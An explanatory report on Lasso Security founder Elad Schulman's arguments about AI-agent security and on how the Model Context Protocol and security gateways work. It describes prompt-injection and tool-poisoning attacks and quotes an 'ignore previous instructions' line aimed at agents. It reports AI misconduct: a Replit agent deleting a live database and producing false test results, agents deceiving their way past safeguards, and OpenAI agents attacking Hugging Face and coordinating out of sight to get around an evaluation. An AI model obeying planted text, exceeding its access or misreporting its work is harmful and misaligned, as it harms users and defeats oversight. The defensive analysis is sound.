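# Elad Schulman on the security of autonomous AI agents and the Model Context Protocol

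## Who Elad Schulman is and what he has said about AI agents

Elad Schulman is an Israeli entrepreneur who runs Lasso Security, a Tel Aviv company that sells security software for generative AI. He and three colleagues founded it in June 2023. In 2025 and 2026 he has argued that AI agents (systems in which a language model takes actions as well as writing text) bring risks that companies' existing security practices do not handle. The written record of this argument is thin, consisting of one short magazine article from May 2025 and some interviews and press quotations.

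### Career and company

Schulman said in The GIST of Govt IT's podcast episode *Fighting Fire with Fire to Secure Federal AI Agents* (27 April 2026) that he has worked in cybersecurity for about 25 years, always for companies that sell it. According to CTech's profile *The Wiz of GenAI security?* (December 2024), he grew up in Petah Tikva, served in the research division of Israeli military intelligence, studied computer science, mathematics and business, and worked at the software firms Mercury and OpTier. He and Ophir Dror then started Segasec, which protected companies against phishing attacks that used fake messages and websites imitating their brands to steal customers' passwords.

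Mimecast, an American email security company, bought Segasec. CTech dates the sale to 2019 and puts the price at $50 million. Schulman says it happened in early 2020, and his speaker biography for the Black Hat security conference, *Elad Schulman* (2024), also gives 2020. A deal made around the end of 2019 would fit both dates. He stayed on for a while as Mimecast's vice president of brand protection and also invested in other people's start-ups.

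He told The GIST of Govt IT that when he tried the new AI tools in late 2022, he asked himself who was going to secure them and had no answer. He breaks a chatbot late one night in a livelier version on *Bold in the Wild West*, a podcast from Entrée Capital, Lasso's largest early investor. He brought in Dror, Lior Ziv and Yuval Abadi, who had all worked with him before. They decided that AI security would be the next big thing, though he now admits "we didn't know what that is."

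Their first answer had little to do with agents. Employees were pasting salary spreadsheets, CVs and client contracts into ChatGPT, and Lasso's software spotted such files and blocked the upload. Schulman told CTech that older filters look for fixed patterns, so they catch a credit card number typed in digits but miss the same number spelled out in words. Asked whether careless staff or outside attackers were the greater danger, he said "the main threat is often internal." Only one remark in that interview relates to his later focus on agents. He said that someone had instructed an AI tool that same week to transfer money to a particular account, and that it had done so. He did not name the tool or the victim.

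By September 2026, agents were central to Lasso's business. SiliconANGLE's *Lasso Security launches CPU-only AI guardrail, raises $30M* (2026) put total investment at more than $37 million and named BMW and the US Department of Homeland Security among the customers. Lasso said it covered tens of thousands of agents and that revenue had grown more than 500% in a year, but it did not disclose the revenue. CTech's earlier profile gives inconsistent sales figures, crediting the company with nearly $1 million in sales and, further down, quoting Schulman as claiming "over seven figures."

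He has a direct commercial interest in the subject. Lasso Security's *llms.txt* (2026), a file the company publishes for AI systems to read, lists software that finds a company's agents, manages their access and filters their traffic. It also specifies when AI systems should recommend Lasso. Lasso Security's team page, *Get to know Lasso*, lists CyberArk as a backer, and CyberArk includes Lasso in its venture portfolio. CyberArk sells identity security, which is relevant to Schulman's claim that today's identity systems fail when the user is an agent. The team page also lists Swish, the firm behind The GIST of Govt IT, as a backer, so Schulman was speaking with an investor in Lasso in the podcast interview quoted above.

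### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

A sales department might use an assistant to read its mail and keep its customer database up to date. If the assistant is only a chatbot, a clerk pastes in an email, the chatbot suggests changing the customer's address, and the clerk makes the change in the database. Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, says the person becomes the model's hands.

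An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, often over many steps. For example, when a customer emails a change of address, the model can look up the customer, update the address and send a confirmation without a clerk's involvement.

The model still produces only text. When it "changes the address", it writes a request in a fixed format, known as a tool call, for a named tool to run with certain inputs. Ordinary software around the model reads the request and carries it out. This separation matters for security because another program can block the request before the software acts on it.

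The database only accepts changes from authorized users, so the assistant needs its own account and a password or key. Security people call an account or credential that belongs to software a non-human identity. Such accounts are much older than language models, and a nightly backup script has one. But the script does the same thing every night, while the agent chooses its next step based on what it has just read.

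The text an AI assistant reads may come from a stranger. The model receives its owner's instructions and the incoming mail as one run of text, with no reliable mark of where the instructions end and the data begins. If an email contains a line telling the assistant to send the full customer list to an outside address, a clerk would find that odd, but the model may comply. Since its account has permission to read the list and send mail, the attacker never has to break into anything. This attack is called prompt injection, and it works when a model follows text as an instruction that it should treat as data.

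Schulman's definition of prompt injection has shifted a little. In 2024 he told CTech that attackers insert "crafted prompts or instructions into a model to alter its intended purpose", and his examples were mostly of people entering malicious prompts into a company's chatbot. His example in the 2026 podcast was an agent that reads through a database, finds a hidden command to ignore its instructions and delete everything, and obeys. He also calls this a "jailbreak", a term many researchers reserve for a user talking a model out of its safety rules. He closed the episode with a half-joking demonstration, telling "all the agents out there" to ignore previous instructions and read about Lasso. An agent summarising the transcript would receive that line in the same input as the rest of the text.

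### How the Model Context Protocol works

Developers used to write a separate connector for nearly every pairing of an AI application with a tool such as a mail system or database. In November 2024 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, launched the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets any application that supports it connect to any tool that also does. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports 400 million downloads a month for the protocol's developer kits, four times the figure at the start of the year. Automated builds inflate counts of this kind, but the growth is clear.

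MCP has a host, clients and servers. The host is the AI application, here the mail assistant. A server is a program that offers something to the host, and it can run on the user's own laptop or on a remote machine. The host creates one client for each server to communicate with it. Under the specification in force when Schulman wrote his article, Model Context Protocol (2025), a server can offer tools, resources and prompts. In the example, a tool might change a customer's record, a resource might be the price list that the assistant consults, and a prompt is a ready-made template such as "summarise this account". According to the Model Context Protocol overview, the standard does not cover how the application uses its model, so whoever builds the host largely decides whether a person must approve a change before it goes through.

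Now the email with the new address comes in. The client has already sent the database server a `tools/list` request, and the server has replied with a definition of each tool: its name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema that fixes which inputs it accepts. The host places these definitions before the model together with the email. From there the order of events follows the tools specification in Model Context Protocol (2025). The model selects a tool and fills in the inputs, and the client sends the server a message, which looks like this when cut down to its core (the tool and the customer are invented):

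```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "update_customer",
            "arguments": {"customer_id": "4471",
                          "address": "12 Harbour Street"}}}
```

The server logs in to the database under its account, changes the record and returns a result. The matching `id` ties the answer to the request:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7,
 "result": {"content": [{"type": "text",
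                         "text": "Address updated for customer 4471"}],
            "isError": false}}
```

The client passes this result to the model, which may then call the mail server's sending tool or stop. Because the result is also text, it can carry an injected instruction to the model, just as an email can.

The protocol has changed since Schulman wrote about it. In spring 2025, a client and a server began with a handshake and then maintained a session. The version of 28 July 2026 drops both, and each request now carries its own protocol version, client identity and capabilities, according to the project's announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026). In the announcement's sample request, the client identity is a program's name and version number, which the client fills in itself, so it doesn't prove who is making the request.

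### What he wrote and what his colleagues wrote

Schulman's main text on agents is *Agentic AI Is Everywhere* (Schulman, 2025), which Security Magazine published on 15 May 2025. It is the only article on his author page there (Security Magazine, *Elad Schulman*). He covers agents, MCP and non-human identities in a single argument that companies are deploying agents faster than they can oversee them. He describes no incident and gives no data from Lasso's customers.

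In *LLM Security Predictions*, a signed post of 30 December 2024, Schulman (2024) writes almost nothing about software that acts on its own. The "domain-specific LLM agents" he describes are mostly small models specialised for one industry, which a company can run on its own machines. He views them fairly favourably because their narrow scope reduces the attack surface, but adds that smaller firms may lack the skill to protect them and that specialised models may be easier to predict. Lasso Security's *2025 Predictions vs. Reality* (2025), signed "The Lasso Team", lists "The Year Of The Agent" among the predictions the company got right. That assessment is generous, because "agent" there means a system that carries out tasks autonomously. The 2024 post's advice to let external software enforce the important controls, so that the model is never the sole gatekeeper, does apply to such systems.

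His interviews add less about agents than their number suggests. In *Secure Enterprise LLM/GenAI Adoption*, Chris Hughes, who hosts the podcast Resilient Cyber, lists the topics of their conversation, which do not include agents: self-hosted models, coding assistants, invented software packages, and red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weak points).

The April 2026 podcast is much more useful. Schulman told The GIST of Govt IT that anyone in an organisation can now build an agent, and that a discussion he had just had at the White House budget office centred on how an agency can know which agents it has. His approach is to find the agents first, then rank their weaknesses, then protect them as they run. He also stressed that an agent can do harm without an attacker. His example is a household robot told to keep the house clean at all costs, which kills the family and cleans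 up so that the house stays clean permanently.

Schulman also said in the same interview that data security is "irrelevant" in the world of AI, which is more surprising from the head of a company that began by stopping data leaks. He seems to mean that watching the data is no longer enough, since he went on to say that a defender has to compare what an agent was meant to do with what it is actually trying to do, which he calls intent. The podcast's hosts, not Schulman, describe "intent security" as "the new frontier" in their blurb. Lasso sells a product built on the idea, and Schulman's quotation in Help Net Security's *Lasso’s Intent Deputy secures AI agents through real-time behavioral intent analysis* comes from the product's launch.

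Most of his other recorded statements from 2026 are also a sentence or two in support of a product. In Pipeline he called OpenClaw, a popular agent that users can connect to their own files and accounts, "shadow AI with a broader blast radius". Shadow AI is AI that staff use without approval. In September, *Lasso launches AI guardrail LEAP & raises USD $30m* (Mitchell, 2026) quoted him on the need to inspect "not only what agents say, but also what they do". Lasso was launching LEAP, a guardrail that checks what enters or leaves an AI system.

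Readers may attribute some of Lasso's material to Schulman when it comes from other people. In April 2025 the company released an open-source gateway, a program that sits between an agent and its MCP servers. The press release quotes Lior Ziv, the chief technology officer, and Or Oxenberg wrote the launch post. Ophir Dror, the chief product officer, is the speaker in OWASP's webinar on the protocol, *Why MCP Agents Are the Next Cyber Battleground*. Dror also wrote that without the right security "autonomy becomes an attack surface" in *RSAC 2025 Recap*, a report on that year's RSA security conference (Dror, 2025).

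Lasso's founders described MCP differently. In a recap published on 12 May 2025, three days before Schulman's article, Dror presented MCP as an initiative "for securing agent orchestration" and said Lasso would integrate with it as it evolved, although the company had already released its gateway in April. Schulman described MCP as a standard for connecting agents to tools, and complained that many agents built on it lacked basic protections.

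## Why agents that hold permissions and chain actions are a different risk

### How agents entered Schulman's argument

For most of 2024, Schulman worried about what people typed into AI systems and what the systems returned. In May, Lasso Security's *RSAC 2024 Interview by TheCUBE & NYSE* (2024) quoted him on "new attacks like jailbreaks, prompt injections, and data leaks". A week later, Schulman (2024) wrote about the RSA security conference at some length in *Recap* without mentioning AI agents.

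In December, Schulman still told CTech that leaks by employees were the main threat, and he mentioned an AI tool that transferred money on command only in passing. The reason he gave, that these programs "will go to great lengths to execute the instructions they receive," is closer to his later argument. His other examples concerned what chatbots say, such as a car company's chatbot answering irrelevant questions or revealing the size of recent deals.

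In his predictions of 30 December 2024, Schulman mostly used "agents" to mean small specialised models. He cited a Gartner forecast that half of the generative AI models in companies would be specialised by industry or function by 2027. He also warned about leaks of system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and attacks on the documents a model retrieves. Others in the industry were already writing about agents that plan and act on their own. Government Technology's *The Top 25 Security Predictions for 2025*, a round-up from the same month, put agentic AI first among the trends that recurred in security companies' forecasts.

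When Lasso Security scored the predictions in November 2025, it admitted that two were wrong, both from the passage on specialised models. Companies had settled on a few general-purpose models, and small models had not proved safer. Schulman told The GIST of Govt IT in 2026 that the founders had realised early on that AI would "take actions", but his published statements from 2024 contain little evidence of this.

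### The argument of May 2025

Schulman's magazine article is the first place where he makes the case about agents that act. He doesn't set it out in steps, but its claims amount to four premises:

1. Agents act across a company's systems with real permissions.
2. An error or a planted instruction carries over into the agent's later steps.
3. The harm is hard to see until it is done.
4. Companies deploy agents faster than their security teams can review them.

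He concludes that agents need "a fundamentally different operational model".

The first premise describes what has changed since 2024. An employee who pastes a salary spreadsheet into a chatbot leaks one spreadsheet, but the sales assistant from the earlier example has standing accounts in the customer database and the mail system, and it can use both all night.

The second premise depends on how agents work. OWASP, an open community that publishes guidance on software security, explains in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* that an agent calls its model repeatedly, using the output of earlier calls to direct later ones. If the sales assistant misreads a customer number at step two, it may still treat that number as correct at step nine.

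Schulman gives no figures, but a small calculation shows how quickly errors add up. Suppose each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, so that a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely. The chance that 50 steps all go right is then

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$$

or about 60%. At 200 steps it is 13%. To complete 50 steps without a mistake 95% of the time, the agent would have to get each one right about 99.9% of the time.

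Real errors are not independent. An agent that misunderstands its task at the outset may get nearly everything wrong, which concentrates errors in a few runs and leaves more of the others flawless. In the extreme case, where one run in a hundred fails at every step and the rest make no errors, 99% of runs are flawless even though each step still has a 1% error rate. Agents can also correct mistakes. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats against agents, describes designs in which the agent reviews and corrects its past actions, but warns that such self-review can also entrench a falsehood when the agent relies on its own earlier mistake. The 60% is therefore the share of flawless runs if errors are independent, and doesn't measure how often a real agent fails at its job.

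An attacker can cause errors deliberately. He chooses the text that the agent reads, can test wordings on a similar model beforehand, and can send as many emails as he likes. If one crafted email in a hundred works, sending a hundred gives him a 63% chance of at least one success (again assuming independence). Once an email works, the agent's reliability helps him. At the same 99% success rate per step, the agent will find the customer list, read it and mail it out 97% of the time. A more reliable agent makes fewer accidental mistakes, but it also carries out planted instructions more reliably, unless it gets better at recognising them.

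### The threats he lists

Schulman names seven main threats and describes each in a few words at most. OWASP defines all seven in more detail, and the differences between them are easiest to see in the sales assistant example.

In tool abuse, a stranger's email gets the assistant to use a permitted tool for a purpose its owner never intended. OWASP's example is a booking system that an attacker tricks into reserving 500 seats instead of one. In privilege escalation, the agent gains access it should not have. An attacker might persuade it to take on administrator rights for supposed troubleshooting and then exploit a faulty setting to keep them. In impersonation, someone else uses the agent's existing permissions. A thief who finds the assistant's access key can log in to the database under its name without talking to the model, so a guardrail on the model's conversations would not stop the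 thief.

Memory poisoning and cascading hallucination both put false information into later decisions. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants it in the agent's stored memory, and the damage may come weeks later, in a conversation with someone else. In OWASP's example, an attacker repeatedly tells an AI travel agent that charter flights are free, until it starts booking them without payment. A cascading hallucination starts with something the model made up. The agent saves it, relies on it and perhaps passes it to a second agent, which treats it as fact. In most of OWASP's scenarios for cascading hallucination, however, an attacker supplies the first falsehood, which makes them hard to distinguish from memory poisoning.

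An agent can pursue misaligned goals without any attacker being involved. A trading agent told to maximise profit may place trades that its owner's rules forbid, and Schulman adds that some agents use deception to get around safeguards. Resource exhaustion, the most mundane of the seven, happens when an agent takes on so much work that it runs out of computing power or uses up its quota of calls to an outside service. OWASP describes this as a deliberate attack, but Schulman says it can also happen by accident, which is plausible because an agent can start new tasks by itself.

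Schulman credits these threats to OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, which seems to be the wrong document. None of the ten titles in OWASP's *2025 Top 10 Risk & Mitigations for LLMs and Gen AI Apps* mentions memory poisoning, cascading hallucination or impersonation, but the agentic guide uses all three terms. OWASP dates the guide to 17 February 2025, three months before the article. The guide's first ten threats all appear in Schulman's text, including two that he discusses elsewhere in the piece (untraceable actions, and floods of requests that wear down human reviewers). The current edition is from December 2025, but OWASP (2025) called it a "minor update", so the first ten threats were very probably in the original.

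*The Top Agentic AI Security Threats You Need to Know in 2026*, on Lasso Security's own website, goes through the same ten threats in the same order, correctly credits the agentic guide and contrasts it with the LLM list. The slip is understandable, because the guide's cover carries the name of the wider project, "OWASP Top 10 for LLM Apps & Gen AI".

The agentic guide is a threat model, a systematic list of what could go wrong, and most of its scenarios are invented. It supports Schulman's claim that agents can be tricked into abusing their tools, but it has no figures on how often that happens.

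### The objection that these are old problems

The guide also ties most of its threats to entries in the older list. For instance, tool abuse and privilege escalation fall partly under "Excessive Agency", and resource exhaustion is related to "Unbounded Consumption". Itzik Alvas goes further in *3 Takeaways from the OWASP Agentic AI Security Research*, writing that agents amplify existing threats and don't really bring entirely new ones. Alvas runs Entro Security, which sells protection for agents and non-human identities.

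Schulman has a good case. The sales assistant that mails out the customer list combines two problems security engineers have long known about. It has excess privilege, meaning more access than its job requires, and it is a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its own authority on their behalf.

The standard remedies also still work. OWASP describes an assistant that only needs to summarise a user's email but uses a plugin that can also send messages. A malicious email gets it to search the inbox for secrets and forward them. The owner could install a plugin that only reads mail, give the assistant a read-only login, or require the user to press "send". Any of these would stop the theft even if the model followed the email's instructions.

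The best reply is that a language model is what Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) calls an "inherently confusable deputy". In December 2025 the NCSC compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into, say, the name field of a web form and a careless program runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but a language model has no such separation. Developers can train it to favour real instructions, mark which text is data, or scan for attacks, but the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* argues that all of these impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two".

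ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the NCSC as saying that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that the agency advises reducing the likelihood and impact of an attack, and considering not using a language model where the remaining risk is too high.

This reply is correct, but it doesn't establish the "new class of threats" that Schulman announces. An owner can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but the owner of an agent has to assume that someone will eventually fool it and plan for that, largely with familiar limits on access. Schulman's own text shows this, because right after asking for a fundamentally different model, he recommends treating agents "like any other powerful actor in the environment".

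Those limits protect less as an agent becomes more useful. A read-only login is enough for an assistant that summarises mail, but the sales assistant has to read customer records and send messages. OWASP points out that an agent can get around the restrictions on individual tools by combining them, for example by fetching confidential data with one and putting it in a visible reply with another. Least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access it needs, can't remove a danger that comes from access the agent needs.

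### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The Replit incident fits the first three premises well. According to OWASP, an autonomous coding agent from Replit, a software company, hallucinated a fake database, deleted the real one and produced false test results. The agent had permission to delete, its error affected what it did next, and its output hid the damage. Nobody had attacked it. OWASP partly blames poor separation between the test and live systems, an old engineering mistake.

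An attacker slipped a prompt into the public code of Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant, telling it to wipe the user's system, and Amazon unknowingly shipped the altered version to thousands of developers. The prompt didn't work as intended. OWASP, introducing its list of agent risks in December 2025, cites Amazon Q as a case of agents bending legitimate tools into "destructive outputs". The incident shows how exposed such tools are and how widely a planted instruction can spread, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears because the destruction did not happen.

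How easily a company can detect harm depends partly on how it builds its agents. A tool call is a structured request, so ordinary software can record it and stop it. Schulman blames missing logs for much of the problem. But logs help less when an attack strings together permitted actions, because each entry looks normal and the whole sequence can look like ordinary business activity.

Broader evidence came in September 2026, when OWASP (2026) released a new Top 10 for LLM applications after checking its experts' ranking against thousands of real incidents. Excessive Agency rose from sixth place to third. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security vendor that backs the project, said the experts and the incident record agreed most clearly on this risk. The rise supports Schulman's argument, but the announcement gives no incident counts, so the size of the problem remains unclear.

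The rest of the ranking supports Schulman's view less. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection is still first and sensitive information disclosure is second, both ahead of Excessive Agency. Sensitive information disclosure covers more than his 2024 worry about staff pasting files into ChatGPT, but it is the closest category, and its rank makes his later remark that data security is "irrelevant" look premature.

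Schulman offers impressions but no measurements to support his claim that deployment outpaces review. The *Pentester Guide to the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Apps*, published by Cobalt, which sells security testing, reports that 36% of security leaders say demand for generative AI has outpaced their ability to manage its risks. The figure is undated and covers generative AI in general rather than agents, and nearly two-thirds of those leaders evidently did not say so. Schulman's claim may well be true, but agents that skip review are hard to count.

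The largest incident so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the work of three outside researchers who spent a total of six days at OpenAI. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) summarises the finding that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, rather than the one or two previously believed. Around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, trying to work out how to get past a hacking evaluation.

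That strongly supports the claims that agents can chain actions across systems and that people notice the extent of the harm late. Of the threats on Schulman's list, the pursuit of misaligned goals fits this case best. However, he writes about office agents, and his first premise concerns permissions that a company grants them itself. The agents in this case were taking a test of hacking skill and broke into a system that had given them no access. Hugging Face could not have protected itself by reviewing its own agents' permissions, and Schulman's article says little about how a company should defend itself against someone else's agents.

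## Risks in MCP servers and the gateway Lasso released

### Is the protocol at fault, or the people who deploy it?

In his May 2025 article, Schulman writes that many agents built on MCP "lack encryption, identity validation, or consistent logging", which makes tampering hard to detect. He also makes the stronger claim that without logging and authentication it becomes "nearly impossible" to trace what happened or who is in control. He gives no figures for either claim. Lasso had made much the same complaint a month earlier in the launch post for its gateway. Schulman leaves out Oxenberg's qualification in that post that "MCP isn't inherently insecure", although its implementations often are.

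The difference affects who can fix the problem. Each developer who left out a login that the standard offers has to add it, but if the standard has no login, its maintainers have to write one. MCP began without one. Model Context Protocol (2025) lists a "comprehensive authorization framework" among the additions of 26 March 2025, seven weeks before Schulman's article.

The framework uses OAuth, the system behind "log in with Google" buttons. When the sales assistant's client first contacts a remote database server, the server refuses the request. The client then opens a browser window, where the user logs in and approves access. An authorization server issues an access token, a string of characters that works as a temporary pass. The client attaches the token to every later request, and the database server checks it each time.

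All of this is optional under the framework's own text, Model Context Protocol (2025), and applies only to connections over HTTP, the protocol of the web. A server on the user's own laptop usually communicates with the host over STDIO, a direct channel between two programs on one machine, and should take its credentials from the settings it receives at startup. A local server without a login therefore complies with the standard. The November 2025 version, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), kept authorization optional, and WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, reports that it is still optional in the July 2026 version.

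Since June 2025, the Model Context Protocol has required clients to specify which server a token is for, so that a malicious server can't obtain tokens that work on other servers. The July 2026 changes forbid clients from reusing credentials issued by one authorization server with another. The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees the protocol, says that these changes add no fundamentally new authorization concepts. They don't address prompt injection, because a sales assistant that follows instructions in a stranger's email still has a valid token and the server accepts its calls.

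The July 2026 revision also deprecates MCP's built-in Logging feature. That feature only let a server send status messages to a client that asked for them and was never an audit trail, so deprecating it should not worsen the problem with logs that Schulman complained about. The maintainers now direct developers to OpenTelemetry, a common standard for recording what software does, and have added conventions for following one request through several programs.

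The best independent check on Schulman's claim is *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, guidance that the US National Security Agency (NSA) published in May 2026. The agency found that many implementations omit authentication entirely and that many keep minimal logs or none. It also notes that MCP cannot enforce encryption and relies on the underlying connection to provide it. These findings support Schulman's modest claim, although the NSA gives no counts either.

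The NSA criticizes the protocol more harshly than Oxenberg did, calling its design "flexible and underspecified". That seems fair, because if security is optional and developers can set up a server in minutes, many will skip the security. Schulman's stronger claim describes agents that lack logs. It would go too far as a claim about MCP itself, because a program placed between the agent and the server can record every tool call.

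### How Lasso's gateway works

Lasso (2025) announced such a program, called MCP Gateway, on 15 April 2025. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the public code repository to the day before and lists its licence as MIT, which lets anyone use and change the code.

An AI application such as Claude's desktop program has a configuration file that lists the MCP servers to start. To install the gateway, the user moves those entries under a single new entry for the gateway. The application then starts only the gateway, which starts the other servers. According to the package page, PyPI's *MCP Gateway*, the agent sees just two tools. `get_metadata` returns a description of what the servers behind the gateway offer, and `run_tool` runs any of the servers' functions. The gateway can therefore inspect each request before passing it on, and each response before returning it.

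Plugins do the inspecting and recording, and the user has to switch each one on:

| Plugin | What it does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| `basic` | Masks ten kinds of access token and other secrets | Nothing further |
| `presidio` | Masks personal data such as card numbers, email addresses and phone numbers | A separate installation |
| `lasso` | Covers secrets, personal data, prompt injection, harmful content and a company's own policies | A key from Lasso, whose online service checks the content |
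| `xetrack` | Records tool calls in a log file or database | A separate installation |

The package page includes a harmless test in which the user saves a file containing a Hugging Face access token and asks the agent to read the file and return the token. The agent calls `run_tool` with the file's location. The `basic` plugin finds no secret in the request, so the gateway forwards it to a file server, which reads the file and returns the full text. The plugin recognises the token in the returned text and masks it before the gateway passes the text to the agent.

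The agent can now report that the file contains a token, but the gateway hides the token itself from the model, so the agent can't reveal it even if a planted instruction tells it to send the token to an attacker. The original file is unchanged, and the file server has handled the full token, so the gateway can't protect the token from a malicious file server.

### The four risks Lasso names

Lasso's release lists four risks and says the gateway "directly mitigates" them. The free plugins address data exposure and missing logs but do little about prompt or command injection.

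The `basic` and `presidio` plugins partly address the risk of data exposure. `basic` covers ten kinds of secret, but not a password written in an ordinary sentence. Schulman had told CTech that older filters miss a card number spelled out in words, and Lasso's free plugin probably has a similar weakness. Masking can also interfere with an agent's work. The sales assistant needs a customer's email address to send a confirmation, but `presidio` masks email addresses.

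Only the `lasso` plugin covers prompt injection. The release defines it unusually narrowly, as hidden instructions in tool descriptions or parameter hints, which the agent reads before it calls a tool. Yet the early README on Ecosyste.ms describes no scan of tool descriptions. Lasso added a scanner later. Neither the plugin nor the scanner can catch every wording of an attack.

In **command injection**, a tool inserts unchecked input into a command that the computer then runs. If a tool expects a file name and someone supplies a file name followed by a command to delete the folder, a server that doesn't check the input may delete the folder. None of the listed plugins checks for this. A company could write its own plugin or policy, but the proper fix is for the server to reject anything that isn't a file name. The NSA also recommends running tools in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits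 what a successful attack can reach.

**Missing logs.** The `xetrack` plugin logs tool calls well. Its sample record includes the time, server, tool, input and full response, but has no field for the person or agent behind the call. Such a log can show what happened, which addresses half of Schulman's complaint, but not "who's really in control". Because it stores full responses, it may also become another place where sensitive data accumulates.

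### What Lasso shipped and whether it was first

Lasso's texts were inconsistent about what the gateway could do at launch. In the post of 16 April, Oxenberg described risk scoring for MCP servers and real-time status monitoring as planned, but the early README listed both as existing features. Oxenberg also wrote that the dashboard was only for customers of a Lasso product, while the release and the README presented it as part of the gateway. A developer who downloaded the free code in April 2025 got a working proxy with masking and optional logs, but would have needed a Lasso account for prompt injection checks.

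By version 1.2.1, the gateway had a form of risk scoring. A scanner rates each server's reputation before the gateway loads it, using data from GitHub and two software marketplaces, and blocks any server that scores too low. It also searches tool descriptions for hidden instructions. Users can override a block by changing one word in the configuration file. Reputation is a rough guide to safety, since a popular server can have a serious flaw and a well-built new one has no reputation yet.

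Lior Ziv, Lasso's chief technology officer, wrongly called the product "the world's first MCP Gateway with security built-in". Solo.io, a cloud networking company, had announced an open-source MCP gateway twelve days earlier, on 3 April, and promised authentication and authorization for the connected servers and logging and tracing of all tool calls. In the release, Lasso also claimed more narrowly that its gateway was the first "security-centric" product for MCP designed for agent development. That claim is easier to defend, because Solo.io's announcement was mostly about managing large numbers of tools and didn't mention masking secrets or detecting prompt injection.

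The project drew modest interest at first, with 92 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users) by 18 April 2025. The README for version 1.2.1 still recommends testing with Sonnet 3.7, a Claude model from early 2025, which suggests nobody has thoroughly revised it since then.

Lasso has also added its filters to a gateway made by another company, Portkey. Portkey's *Securing the MCP Gateway* announces that the filters will check every tool call passing through the gateway, adding less than 50 milliseconds. They also score servers' risk continuously and check whether each call fits the agent's stated objective. Only enterprise customers can buy the integration. Portkey writes that Lasso's models were trained on over 3,000 attack patterns, but the post doesn't include the share of attacks they catch or how often they block legitimate work.

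### Rival gateways

Docker, whose software packages programs into isolated containers, released an open-source gateway in July 2025. Docker (2025) describes options to block secrets, log calls and verify signatures, which show whether a server's container comes from its supposed publisher. An administrator can also choose which tools the agent sees. In Docker's example, the agent gets only one web search tool and three Wikipedia tools. Like a read-only mail plugin, this limits what a planted instruction can do even if it gets past a text filter.

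IBM's open-source ContextForge has more identity controls than Lasso's free gateway, which offers no login for users or agents. Criveti's *Available Now* lists ContextForge's features as single sign-on, access rules based on a user's role, complete audit trails, and more than 35 security plugins. The package page for Lasso's gateway lists no encryption of traffic. Of the three faults Schulman named, Lasso's open-source code addresses only the missing logs.

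Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* requires every part of the gateway to refuse a request if it encounters an error. This is safer than letting the request through unchecked, but a faulty scanner can then stop all the agents behind it from working. The specification also provides for comparing each tool's definition with a saved copy, so that the gateway can detect changes made by the server's owner.

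### Traffic and attacks that a gateway misses

A gateway can only inspect the traffic that passes through it. A developer using Lasso's gateway can add a server alongside it in the same configuration file, and the agent will connect to that server directly. An agent that can run commands on the computer may also reach an outside service without using MCP. To prevent this, a company has to block other routes on its network or on employees' machines. The NSA advises sending outgoing traffic through a filter that only permits approved addresses, and regularly scanning the network for unauthorised MCP servers.

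The July 2026 revision makes network controls easier to build. According to Model Context Protocol, HTTP requests must now carry the method and the tool's name in headers, which are short labels outside the main message, so a gateway can block a tool without reading the rest. A gateway that reads only the headers can detect a call to the mail tool, but not what the mail contains or who will receive it. It also depends on the headers being accurate, and the revision defines an error for requests whose headers and message don't match. Local STDIO connections don't have these headers.

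Gateways also concentrate risk. ContextForge maintains the credentials for the tools behind it, and Docker's gateway stores secrets on the machine where it runs. This is tidier than leaving keys on dozens of laptops and lets a company withdraw access quickly, but someone who breaks into the gateway may gain access to every connected system. Careless setup makes a break-in more likely. ContextForge's sample quick-start command opens the service on all network connections and sets the administrator's password to "changeme", which some users will presumably keep.

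The NSA considers security proxies for MCP limited and "still maturing". It says they may partly reduce the risks and recommends caution when they handle sensitive data.

### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, states that deployments of MCP and agents have already leaked data and that researchers have reported several critical vulnerabilities. The NSA describes cases "identified and/or exploited in the real world", a phrase that covers both attacks and laboratory demonstrations. The cases show that the weaknesses are real, but they do not show how often criminals use them.

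The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack in which an assistant was connected to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server's tool description contained instructions that led the assistant to fetch and expose the user's messages, so the attack did not require breaking into WhatsApp. The description looked harmless at installation and changed after the server's second use. Lasso's later scanner looks for such hidden instructions, but it checks a server before loading it and could miss a later change. A gateway that compares definitions with a saved copy, as Microsoft's specification provides, would be more likely to catch the change.

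Invariant Labs also showed a problem with the GitHub server, which developers use to let agents work on their code. Users gave the server access to all their repositories, private and public, so an attacker who took control of the agent's tools could copy private material into a public repository. The users' permissions allowed both reading the private material and publishing it. Lasso's `basic` plugin would have masked recognised access tokens in the stolen files and let the rest through. A gateway that hid the publishing tool would have stopped the leak. Limiting the GitHub credential to one repository would also have stopped it, without a gateway.

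Gateways are more useful against confusion over names. Some MCP clients can't specify which server a tool belongs to, so an attacker can offer a tool with the same name as a legitimate one and have the agent call it instead. A gateway with a central list of approved servers and tools can block the attacker's tool, unless someone has approved the attacker's server by mistake.
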